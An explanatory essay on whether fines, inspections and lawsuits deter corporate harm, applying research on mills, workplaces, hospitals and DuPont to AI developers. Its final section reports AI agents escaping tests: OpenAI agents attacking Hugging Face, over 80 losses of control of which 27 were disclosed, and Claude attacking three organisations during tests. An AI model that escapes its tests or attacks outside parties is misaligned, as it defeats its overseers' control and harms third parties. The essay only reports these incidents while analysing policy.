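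His objection also applies to AI developers, because a developer could file every report the law requires and still release a dangerous model. A count of its violations would therefore be a poor guide to whether penalties protect anyone. Harm is easier to measure directly in factories, where injuries happen every year, than in the AI industry, where the worst feared harms have never happened. The reviews also contain little evidence on comparable products. Nearly half of the effect sizes in the 2014 review concerned environmental offences, and only about one in 159 concerned consumer safety.

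### Why an average can hide an effect

Regulators tend to inspect and punish the companies that cause the most trouble. Suppose that, without inspections, 50 careful plants would each commit two violations a year and 50 careless ones would each commit ten. An inspector visits 40 of the careless plants and ten of the careful ones, and each visit cuts that plant's violations by a fifth. The inspected plants then average 6.7 violations and the others 3.6. Someone who compared only these averages might conclude that inspections nearly double violations, even though they reduce them.

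In a study of paper mills in the 1980s, *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, Gray and Shadbegian (2005) found the expected positive relationship between enforcement and compliance only after allowing for how regulators choose their targets. Targeting could also explain why the differences and correlations in the Campbell review disagree, since a regulator may keep returning to its worst offenders. Simpson and colleagues suggest instead that too much regulation might provoke companies into defiance, but they call this conjecture.

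The opposite error is also possible. Workplace injuries usually fall soon after a sudden rise, so an inspection that follows a bad year may get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

Inspections also affect the records that researchers rely on. An inspector who finds violations may come back to check on them and find more. In the late 1980s the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, probably because managers started recording injuries.

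Most studies compare companies that a regulator has punished with companies it hasn't, so they can miss general deterrence, which is a penalty's effect on other companies. If a fine frightens the whole industry, both groups improve and the comparison shows little or no effect.

### Fines at paper mills

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) measured this wider effect using records from 1988 to 1996 on 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so violations appeared in the records whether or not an inspector had visited.

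For each mill and month, Shimshack and Ward checked whether the mill had exceeded its permitted discharge, whether the local regulator had fined any mill in the past year, and whether it had fined that mill. They controlled for each mill's average record of inspections, fines and emissions, and for differences between states and years. Because regulators may target inspections at mills they expect to break the rules, they also used the rate at which the regulator inspected other mills to help estimate the effect of an inspection.

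A fine on one mill reduced the probability of a violation across the state by about 64 percent in the following year and 27 percent in the year after that. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the fine's effect on the regulator's reputation. Regulators punished few of the violations they detected, so managers were unsure how strict the regulators were, and a fine on another mill was good evidence that they were serious.

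The effect is smaller in absolute terms, because only a little over 2 percent of mills broke their limits in an average month, but it is still large for a single fine. A state with ten mills would have had about two and a half violations a year. One fine would have prevented about one and a half in the first year and fewer than one in the second.

The size of the fine mattered less than whether there was one. Shimshack and Ward estimated that a 1 percent larger fine reduced violations in the state by about 0.11 percent in the following year. If that relationship held for bigger changes, doubling a fine would reduce violations by only about 7 percent. This fits the view that certainty deters more than severity, but doesn't test it directly. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, this study and other early studies of regulatory compliance estimated the two effects separately without formally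 comparing them.

Formal notices and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine. The mills already received about one inspection a year and reported their own violations every month, so the regulator would have learned little from another visit. Inspections should matter more in industries where a regulator has no other way to discover a violation. This may explain why these results seem to contradict Schell-Busey and colleagues' finding that regulatory policy works better than punishment.

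Regulators did not choose at random when to fine a mill. A regulator that had just imposed a fine may also have become stricter in ways the records don't show, in which case the fine's measured effect would include the effect of that strictness. Mills could also have responded by hiding violations instead of preventing them. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, including in the year after a fine, and found no significant difference. Mills also had a reason not to falsify reports, since doing so deliberately could lead to prison.

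### Random inspections

Random selection avoids the bias that arises when regulators choose which businesses to inspect. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly picked some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these businesses, each with a different business in the same industry and part of the state that the regulator could have picked but did not.

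Levine (2012) testified to Congress that injuries in the study fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent. The improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the companies' own safety logs, so better record-keeping after an inspection could not distort the results. They found no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival.

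The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers did not know exactly which businesses had been in the draw and had to construct the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected businesses to visit. For these reasons, the Department of Labor rated the study's evidence for cause and effect as moderate.

The same three researchers later ran a larger and more rigorous test. They studied 13,251 highly hazardous workplaces that were in a lottery OSHA used to choose which sites to inspect between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, workplaces selected by the lottery had 3 percent fewer serious injuries than those not selected, in the year of the inspection and the three years after it. Only about 80 percent of the selected workplaces were inspected,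 so the estimated effect of an inspection itself was a 4 percent reduction.

Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, calls this result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence, because it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within three years anyway, which probably made the difference look smaller. Even so, the better design produced a smaller effect, which is consistent with the Campbell review. If the effect is real, inspections are a bargain for OSHA, since each one cost about $3,400 and prevented an average of 0.8 serious injuries.

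Neither study measured the effect of the threat alone. All the workplaces in the lottery knew, or could have known, that they might be inspected, so any precautions they took out of fear would appear in both groups. Inspections can also reduce injuries without deterring anyone, since an inspector may point out a hazard that the manager had missed. Predicting how companies respond to fines requires knowing whether deterrence or the inspector's advice reduced injuries, though a regulator doesn't need to know this.

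### Publicity and escalating penalties

Matthew Johnson, one of the three researchers, examined publicity in a 2020 study. OSHA had begun to issue press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff had committed similar violations, so the publicity probably explained any differences in how other companies behaved afterwards. Johnson found that other workplaces complied better after OSHA had publicised a violation nearby, which means that they, like the paper mills, responded to a penalty that someone else had received.

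Companies may not hear of a penalty unless it is publicised. In *How to Punish a Corporation*, van Rooij and Fine cite research in which companies did not know how regulators enforced the law and failed to recognise major cases. They warn that publicity can backfire if it reveals that punishment is rare. They also report that several American agencies collected well under half of the fines they imposed, and that the Justice Department collected only 4 percent. A company that knew this would have reason to take an announced fine much less seriously.

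Regulators can also penalize repeat offenders more harshly. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives closer scrutiny and larger fines to plants with a record of serious violations. In 2020, the economists Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer modeled how plants decide whether to invest in pollution controls under this policy, and fitted the model to data on real plants. In the model, pollution did much more damage when the agency imposed the same total fines without treating repeat offenders more harshly.

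Escalating penalties can work because a plant that commits a small violation today also risks heavier penalties for later ones. This threat would be weaker for a company that gives little weight to the future. The result also depends on the model's assumptions, because the economists simulated a world without escalation rather than observing one.

### Companies that offend again

Repeat offending is fairly common among large American companies, though it should be rare if penalties deter the companies that pay them. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin (2021) examined federal prosecutions of public companies between 2001 and 2018, including cases that prosecutors settled without a conviction. Of 272 companies, 51 (about 19 percent) faced prosecution more than once.

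Repeat offenders paid larger fines but were also much bigger, so the fines were far smaller relative to their size.

| | One-time offenders | Repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average fine | $122 million | $256 million |
| Fine as a share of assets | 16.84% | 0.22% |
| Fine as a share of revenue | 19.28% | 0.55% |
| Fine as a share of market value | 19.67% | 0.42% |

Fines also became smaller relative to assets and revenue when a company reoffended. Lund and Sarin conclude that large companies may treat fines as a cost of doing business. They cite the bank HSBC, which paid $1.9 billion in 2012 for helping drug cartels launder money. It later reached a second agreement with prosecutors over fraud in currency trading and a third over helping clients evade tax.

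Company size alone could produce much of the pattern in these figures, so they do not prove that small fines caused the repeat offences. Lund and Sarin acknowledge that large companies have more opportunities to offend. Suppose that fines have no effect, that prosecutions occur independently, and that small companies face an average of 0.05 prosecutions each over the whole period, while companies with ten times the staff face 0.5. About 2.5 percent of the small companies prosecuted once would then be prosecuted again, compared with about 23 percent of the large ones. Prosecutors may also prefer well-known targets.

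Fines may not need to rise with a company's size, either. In the economic model, a penalty should depend on the harm and the chance of escaping punishment, and a $100 million fine offsets a $50 million gain equally well for a large company and a small one. Lund and Sarin reply that crimes by larger companies usually do more harm, which is plausible for a bank with 70 million customers. But they did not measure the harm in each case, so small companies may have committed worse offences for their size.

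Lund and Sarin also consider enforcement as a whole. Corporate prosecutions fell by 29 percent between 2004 and 2014, while total fines generally rose until 2018. Over the 2010s, banks filed more reports of suspected crimes involving insiders, consumers made more complaints about financial companies, and regulators received more tips from whistleblowers. Misconduct may have increased because larger fines didn't make up for a lower chance of punishment, but, as Lund and Sarin concede, people may simply have become more willing to report it.

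An earlier draft, *The Cost of Doing Business* (2020), describes a fine that was almost certainly too small. In 2010, a gas pipeline owned by the Californian utility PG&E exploded and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of several felonies, and the court fined it $3 million, the most the law allowed, and put it under a monitor. Less than two years after the sentence, PG&E's power lines started a wildfire that killed 86 people. The company then sought bankruptcy protection from an estimated $30 billion in liabilities, about 10,000 times the fine. This is another example of the deterrence trap, because the fine was trivial and the liability was more than the company could pay.

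Researchers know little about how companies' offending changes over time. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) found only 33 studies in English or Dutch with at least five years of data, and 27 of those followed the same companies throughout. Many companies offended occasionally, while others offended often or not at all. Some groups kept the same pattern for years, and others changed.

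If a small group of companies offends persistently, a penalty that works on most companies may fail on those that do the most harm. But a company's long official record may reflect how hard regulators look as well as how the company behaves. Most of the studies concern large public companies in the United States, and Kluin and colleagues say it is unknown how criminal, civil and regulatory action together affect a company's later conduct. The studies therefore can't yet show whether persistent offenders ignore penalties or have correctly judged that the penalties are worth paying.

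### Where penalties worked

The clearest successes came where regulators could tell whether a company had broken a rule. Paper mills reported their discharges every month, and safety inspectors could see whether a machine had a guard. Managers also knew what they had to do to comply. Shimshack and Ward note that violations at well-maintained mills were rarely accidental, so managers who wanted to avoid a fine usually could.

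The companies also had recent proof that the regulator would act, either from a fine on a neighbouring mill or from OSHA's press releases. At the mills, formal notices without a fine made no detectable difference. The effect of a fine on other mills fell by more than half in the second year, so a regulator that makes an example of one company and then does nothing should expect the deterrent effect to fade.

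A company's size may affect which kind of enforcement works. Gray and Shadbegian found that mills owned by larger companies responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. Their study covers only one industry in the 1980s, but if large AI developers respond the same way, regulators may need to impose sanctions as well as inspect.

These conditions favour simple rules. A law that requires a developer to publish a safety report before releasing a model is easy to check, like a discharge limit, because anyone can see whether the report exists. A duty to test the model adequately is much harder to enforce, since the regulator must first decide what adequate testing would have been. Penalties are therefore more likely to make developers publish reports than test adequately, although the testing is what might prevent harm.

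## Does the threat of being sued make companies safer?

Findings about fines and inspections may not apply to private lawsuits. A private lawsuit can go ahead without action by a public official, but usually only if a victim knows what caused the harm and thinks suing is worthwhile.

Dangerous companies attract more lawsuits, so comparing companies that face many lawsuits with companies that face few would be misleading. Researchers instead study natural experiments, in which liability law changes in some places but not others. Suppose a state makes it harder to sue hospitals, and injuries there rise from 50 to 54 per 10,000 patients. In states that keep their old law, they rise from 50 to 51. The estimated effect of the change is the difference between the two increases, or three injuries per 10,000 patients. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if injuries would have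 followed the same trend in all of these states had the law not changed.

Researchers have made nearly a dozen attempts, including repeated natural experiments, to find out whether tort law makes driving safer. The evidence is mixed, according to Jotwell, a website where law professors review new scholarship.

### Medical malpractice

Several American states cap noneconomic damages, which compensate patients for harms such as pain and suffering rather than for medical bills or lost earnings. Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas introduced such caps between 2003 and 2005. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable adverse events in hospitals, measured with the official Patient Safety Indicators, then became more common in these five states relative to states without caps.

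The caps weakened the threat of liability. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, a study by Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman found that caps reduced both the rate of claims and the payment per claim. Claims may have become rarer because lawyers who work for a share of the award turn down cases when a cap limits what they can win. Safety could therefore have fallen because lawsuits became less likely, because payments became smaller, or both.

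Zabinski and Black's result concerns certain non-fatal events. Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black studied how damage caps affect medical treatment and spending, and found no evidence that the caps change mortality.

Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, also used hospital records and similar measures of quality, but found no sign that care got worse after caps. They did find that quality scores rose when states that had judged doctors by the customary practice of local colleagues switched to national standards (NBER, *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality*, 2014). Reforms that arguably accepted lower-quality care did not seem to make care worse.

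The two teams may disagree about caps partly because they studied different periods. Frakes and Jena's 2014 version used discharge records from 1979 to 2005. A new cap usually applies only to later lawsuits or injuries, so its effect builds gradually, and these records end before the caps of 2003 to 2005 could have had much effect. Frakes and Jena were therefore mostly measuring older caps. Their failure to find an effect doesn't prove there was none, but it weakens the case for treating Zabinski and Black's result as a general rule about damages.

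The theory of negligence offers another explanation. Suppose a precaution costs a hospital $100,000 a year and prevents $400,000 in expected damages. A cap that halves damages doesn't change the decision, because $200,000 is still more than the precaution costs. But if patients make the hospital pay in only 40 percent of cases, its expected damages are $160,000 without the cap and $80,000 with it, so the cap makes the precaution unprofitable. Lower damages should therefore affect safety mainly where liability was already weak. A higher legal standard gives the hospital a reason to take precautions it previously had no duty to take. Neither team tested this explanation, which is an inference from the model.

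Medical errors happen often and usually cause harm quickly. Patients know which hospital treated them, but they may not know whether an error or their illness made them worse. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice would cause similar harm. So would a coding agent that deletes a customer's files, though the cause of that loss would be easier to trace. The dispute over ChatGPT's part in Adam Raine's death also resembles a malpractice case, because the parties disagree about how far the product, rather than other factors, caused the harm.

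For such harms, the standard of care may matter as much as the size of the damages. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer took the precautions that are usual in the industry. This is similar to judging doctors by local custom, especially when only a handful of companies set the custom. Frakes and Jena's results suggest that an outside standard could improve on industry custom, but the national standards in medicine drew on practices that many doctors already followed, and AI developers have much less experience than doctors of what works.

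### Parent companies and pollution

A company can own a risky business through a subsidiary, a legally separate company. If the subsidiary can't pay for the harm it causes, its parent usually doesn't have to. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studies what happened when a court strengthened this protection.

American law makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated land, even after a site has closed. A cleanup costs $43 million on average and can bankrupt the company responsible. Until 1998, federal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. Elsewhere, plaintiffs generally had to show that the parent had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader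 tests and held that a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form or had operated the polluting facility itself.

The ruling therefore reduced parents' liability in about half of the sample and changed little in the rest. Akey and Appel used plants' reports of their toxic emissions from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants in different regions that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their ground pollution by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others.

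These plants also made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Their output and employment did not change detectably. In the economic model's terms, the companies took less care but did not increase their activity. Investors seem to have recognized the ruling's value, because shares of the parent companies with the most to gain rose by about 1 percent relative to their expected performance around the time the Supreme Court heard the case.

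The effect was concentrated among less solvent subsidiaries, as the judgment-proof problem predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay. It was also concentrated among parents that were close to financial distress, already had environmental liabilities, or paid their executives in ways that rewarded risk.

The 5 to 9 percent figure captures only part of liability's effect, because the subsidiaries still had to pay what they could and separate rules still governed how working plants disposed of waste. The government also pursues many of these cleanup claims, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of private lawsuits. But like defendants in tort cases, the parent companies faced the threat of a bill for damage that had already happened. The plants reported their own emissions, but they had little legal reason to understate them, because the government punished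 false reports and not high figures.

Plants routinely pollute the ground, but their owners rarely have to pay for the cleanup, and the bill may come decades later. Investigators can usually identify the site, but the company that owned it may be bankrupt by then. The closest AI equivalent is damage that the company most directly responsible can't pay for, such as harm caused by a small firm's agents running on a large developer's model. The pollution study suggests that a developer would spend somewhat less on safeguards if it could move its riskiest products into a subsidiary with few assets. The study can't show how much less, because a developer might worry more about its reputation than the owner of an obscure chemical plant would.

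### DuPont and C8

The plant emissions data show what companies did but not how their managers saw the risk. Lawsuits have made thousands of internal documents from the chemical company DuPont public, and Shapira and Zingales (2026) used them in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* to examine whether polluting made financial sense at the time.

DuPont made Teflon at a plant in West Virginia with a chemical called PFOA, or C8. Between 1951 and 2013 it released the chemical into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. PFOA is toxic, does not break down in the environment and accumulates in human blood. In 1984 the company found it in local tap water and called a meeting of senior executives. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it and burn the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but the executives feared for a very profitable business. They carried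 on as before, and production more than doubled.

An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, a total that Shapira and Zingales value at $18.8 million in 1984. They estimate the harm to people's health at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts. If the incinerator had prevented all of that harm, its benefit to society would have been almost twenty times its cost.

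DuPont paid about $1.14 billion, nearly all of it more than twenty years after the meeting. Shapira and Zingales discount the payments at 9.8 percent a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984. The table uses the same rate for each payment whose size is known.

| Year | What DuPont paid for | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | less than $0.1 million |
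| 2005 | Class action over drinking water | $107 million | $15 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with the federal environmental regulator | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of 3,500 personal lawsuits | $670 million | $31 million |
| | Total | $1,144 million | $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total sanctions to $100 million. The incinerator would have reduced DuPont's expected sanctions by that amount times the chance of having to pay, so it was worth buying only if that chance was above about 19 percent. The profits from Teflon don't affect this comparison, because DuPont would have kept them either way.

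The delay removed most of the threat. If DuPont had expected to pay the same amount in 1994, that amount would have been worth about $449 million at the time of the meeting, and the incinerator would have paid for itself if the chance of having to pay was above about 4 percent. Courts can offset some of the effect of delay by adding interest to damages for the years before judgment, and Shapira and Zingales want American courts to do so more aggressively.

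To get the 19 percent figure, Shapira and Zingales assume that the executives were indifferent to risk, cared only about long-term shareholder value and knew exactly what the company would pay if caught. They also leave out damage to DuPont's reputation. If the executives were risk-averse or feared for the company's reputation, the incinerator would have been worthwhile at a lower probability of being caught. A lower estimate of the incinerator's cost would have the same effect. The $18.8 million estimate is roughly the cost of running it forever, while running it until 2013 would have cost about $15 million.

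On the other hand, the calculation may understate the threshold because it treats the whole $100 million as avoidable. DuPont had already been releasing PFOA for 33 years and might have had to pay for that pollution anyway. If the incinerator had removed only half of the liability, the threshold would have been about 38 percent.

Shapira and Zingales doubt that the executives expected even a 19 percent chance of having to pay, because DuPont's liability depended on four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies agreed to represent a local farming family and noticed a passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of documents. DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realising they might have to disclose them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to dangerous substances claim the cost of medical monitoring. And the plaintiffs'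 lawyers spent settlement money on a huge health study that linked PFOA to the six diseases. If the events were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four was about 6 percent.

But that is only the chance of being held liable through one particular route. A whistleblower, a regulator or a different lawyer might have exposed the pollution, so the overall chance of paying must have been higher. Still, a chemical company in 1984 could reasonably have expected to keep a secret. Better evidence for this comes from 1991, when the federal regulator let chemical companies report risks late without facing full penalties. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years.

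It is less clear that DuPont's executives made such a calculation. Shapira and Zingales can't say what probability the executives had in mind, and found no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people. A memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", though it left out important findings. Company insiders did call the chemical DuPont's "number one legal issue", but Shapira and Zingales date this to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another. The executives may have weighed the liability and found it too small to deter them, or they may have persuaded themselves that there was little to worry about. Larger or faster damages would have helped in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

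DuPont was much more careful with its own workers than with people living near the plant. After a study of rats suggested that PFOA could cause birth defects, it moved women out of the unit that handled the chemical. It also set strict exposure limits for employees, but the memo on the meeting contains no assurance that the community's exposure was safe. DuPont possibly treated the two groups differently because a worker's illness would have been much easier to link to the plant than the illness of a neighbour who drank the water. Managers may also have cared more about people they knew.

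The executives faced little personal risk. Of the 29 people on DuPont's board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003, when the press took a serious interest. Shapira and Zingales searched news coverage for the executives named in the documents and found that only the former chief medical officer had received attention over PFOA.

A single case can't show how often liability fails. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it was rich, respected and known for thinking long term, so in theory it should have been among the easier companies to deter. They argue that liability failed to deter it because the harm was slow, spread across many people and hard to trace, and because the company controlled most of the information about it. In 1991 executives refused to pay for further research into PFOA, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier damages could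 have given executives even more reason to avoid learning the truth.

AI could cause comparable harm if a chatbot gradually made many of its users more isolated, or if a hiring system made errors that rejected applicants could not see. Users might never connect the harm to the product, and perhaps only the developer would have enough data to notice a pattern. The lawsuits over suicides came sooner. The Raines sued fifteen months after GPT-4o's launch, and at DuPont's discount rate, a company would value a payment due in three years at about three quarters of its full amount. Liability should therefore influence how developers handle a user's visible crisis more than how they handle a slow change across millions of users.

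### Liability and innovation

Companies can also respond to lawsuits by changing which products they develop. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) combined records of lawsuits and new products from leading makers of medical devices. After lawsuits over a type of device, both the companies being sued and others that made the same type became less likely to introduce new products. They found no such decline in other types of device, and no slowdown in patenting.

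A fall in new products helps patients if the missing products would have been dangerous, but hurts them if those products would have been better than the existing ones, and a count of products can't distinguish between the two cases. The steady rate of patenting suggests that companies kept inventing but became more cautious about what they sold. An AI developer that reacted the same way would keep training new models but release fewer of them. Its customers would be safer, but the public would still face any risk from models the company used internally.

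*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a case in which liability risk rose suddenly and sharply for American suppliers of polymers used in medical implants, rather than for the implant makers. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but patenting in polymers, the suppliers' field, did not change significantly. This is probably because the suppliers could sell their polymers for other uses, while the implant makers could not easily do without them.

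Developers of general-purpose models are in a similar position to suppliers of implant materials when they sell access to smaller companies that build medical or legal tools. If an injured patient can sue the model's developer as well as the company that made the tool, the developer may decide that medical customers bring in too little money to justify the risk. It could then ban medical uses and continue its main business as before. Ball expects plaintiffs to sue the large developer as the easiest target, which would make a ban more likely. A failed implant may take years to hurt someone, but a doctor can see that it has failed. It may be harder to show that the supplier's material was to blame, and a patient harmed by a medical AI tool would have the same difficulty proving that the underlying model was at fault.

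Liability can also create a market for safer technology. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that patenting of medical devices fell after states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. The effect was strongest in the fields of medicine where malpractice claims were most likely. Doctors who fear lawsuits have reason to buy equipment that prevents mistakes, so reducing their liability can reduce demand for it. In a separate study, Galasso and Luo found that patents on radiation equipment increased after widely reported accidents in which patients received too much radiation from medical scans. The increase came mainly from inventions that made the equipment safer. Publicity may have caused this as much as the fear of lawsuits did. Radiation overdoses were also a specific problem that engineers knew how to work on.

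Holding hospitals or law firms liable for the AI tools they use could similarly encourage them to pay for more reliable ones. As De Chiara and colleagues showed, this works only if buyers can tell which tools are reliable. Liability is also more likely to produce a safer product when inventors can measure the hazard, as they can with a dose of radiation. A developer can count how often its model invents a legal citation and sell a version that does so less often, but proving to a customer that a model will never deceive its users would be much harder.

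## What liability and penalties do AI developers face now?

By December 2026, ten American states, a Canadian province and many private plaintiffs had sued OpenAI, and the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the government suits described here has reached a judgment, and the Commission has not fined anyone under its AI Act. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety therefore has plenty of evidence about how likely it is to be sued, but very little about how likely it is to have to pay.

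### How likely is a lawsuit, and how likely is a payment?

Many of the private suits concern suicide, delusions or violence. Bernard and Hendrix report that one advocacy group, Tech Justice Law, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before adding four more in October. California courts have combined many of these into a coordinated proceeding, which should make each case cheaper to pursue.

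Other suits followed a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of concerning behaviour but did not tell the police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Victims' families sued OpenAI in April. Teachers, students and a principal also sued in September, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reported. These suits allege that public relations staff overrode the safety team's advice to alert the authorities, which OpenAI disputes, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

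British Columbia announced its own suit against OpenAI in California on 21 September. The lawyer kylaleelawyer writes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. One obstacle is the choice of court. OpenAI wants a US judge to send the Tumbler Ridge suits to Canada, where it says most of the witnesses are (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). The province replies that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the company's internal reviews, is in the United States (Capriel (2026), in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). The choice of court also affects how much OpenAI might have to pay, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

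Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly claim that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. Florida made similar claims in June, in what its Attorney General called the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman.

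Nine courts will now consider many of the same claims. If each state had a 20 percent chance of winning and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would win would be 87 percent. But the eight October suits share lawyers, long identical passages, and much of their evidence. If all nine states won or lost together, the chance would be only 20 percent. State laws and judges differ, so the figure would probably fall between the two.

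California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

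The case gives a rare indication of how many incidents go undisclosed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, about a third of that number. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these as incidents and that they are not confirmed attacks, so many of them may have harmed nobody. California also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

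Victims who do trace a harm to a model must still prove their case. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show negligence. Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks AI's opacity is less of an obstacle than it seems. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

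The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. It covers commercial software, including AI, and imposes strict liability. If a developer fails to hand over relevant evidence under a court order, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. Many AI claims would otherwise fail for lack of proof. These rules help only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use them.

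### Will regulators and prosecutors act?

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

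In October the Commission asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about three organisations that its Claude model had attacked during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or January. A fine is far from certain, because the Act exempts some research and the agents escaped during internal tests. However, KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes that developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce the risks of developing them and report serious incidents, so the Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of that research. President Trump has accused the EU of targeting American companies with its technology laws, which also gives the Commission a political reason to hesitate.

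The US has no comparable federal law on testing advanced models. The main federal statute specific to AI, the Take It Down Act, deals with intimate images published without consent. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can usually fine a company only if it has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. The agency might therefore first order a developer to change its practices, then impose fines if the developer disobeyed.

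Federal prosecutors have been bringing fewer cases against companies of all kinds. Public Citizen's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* counts 80 corporations prosecuted in the 2024 fiscal year, the fewest in three decades, compared with 304 in 2000. About 72 percent of the 80 had fewer than 50 employees. Another 17 companies, among them Morgan Stanley and eBay, avoided conviction through agreements with prosecutors. Public Citizen, which campaigns for tougher enforcement, also found that the Trump administration inherited at least 188 corporate cases and investigations and halted or dropped 37 of them within its first few months.

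The law firm Gibson Dunn, which defends companies, uses a broader count that includes cases prosecutors formally declined to pursue. Its *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) lists 74 resolutions in 2025, down from 104 in 2024 and 83 in 2023. The money recovered fell from about $8.5 billion to $4.4 billion in a year. Gibson Dunn does not consider the number of cases a dramatic break with earlier years, and notes that complicated investigations always slow when administrations change.

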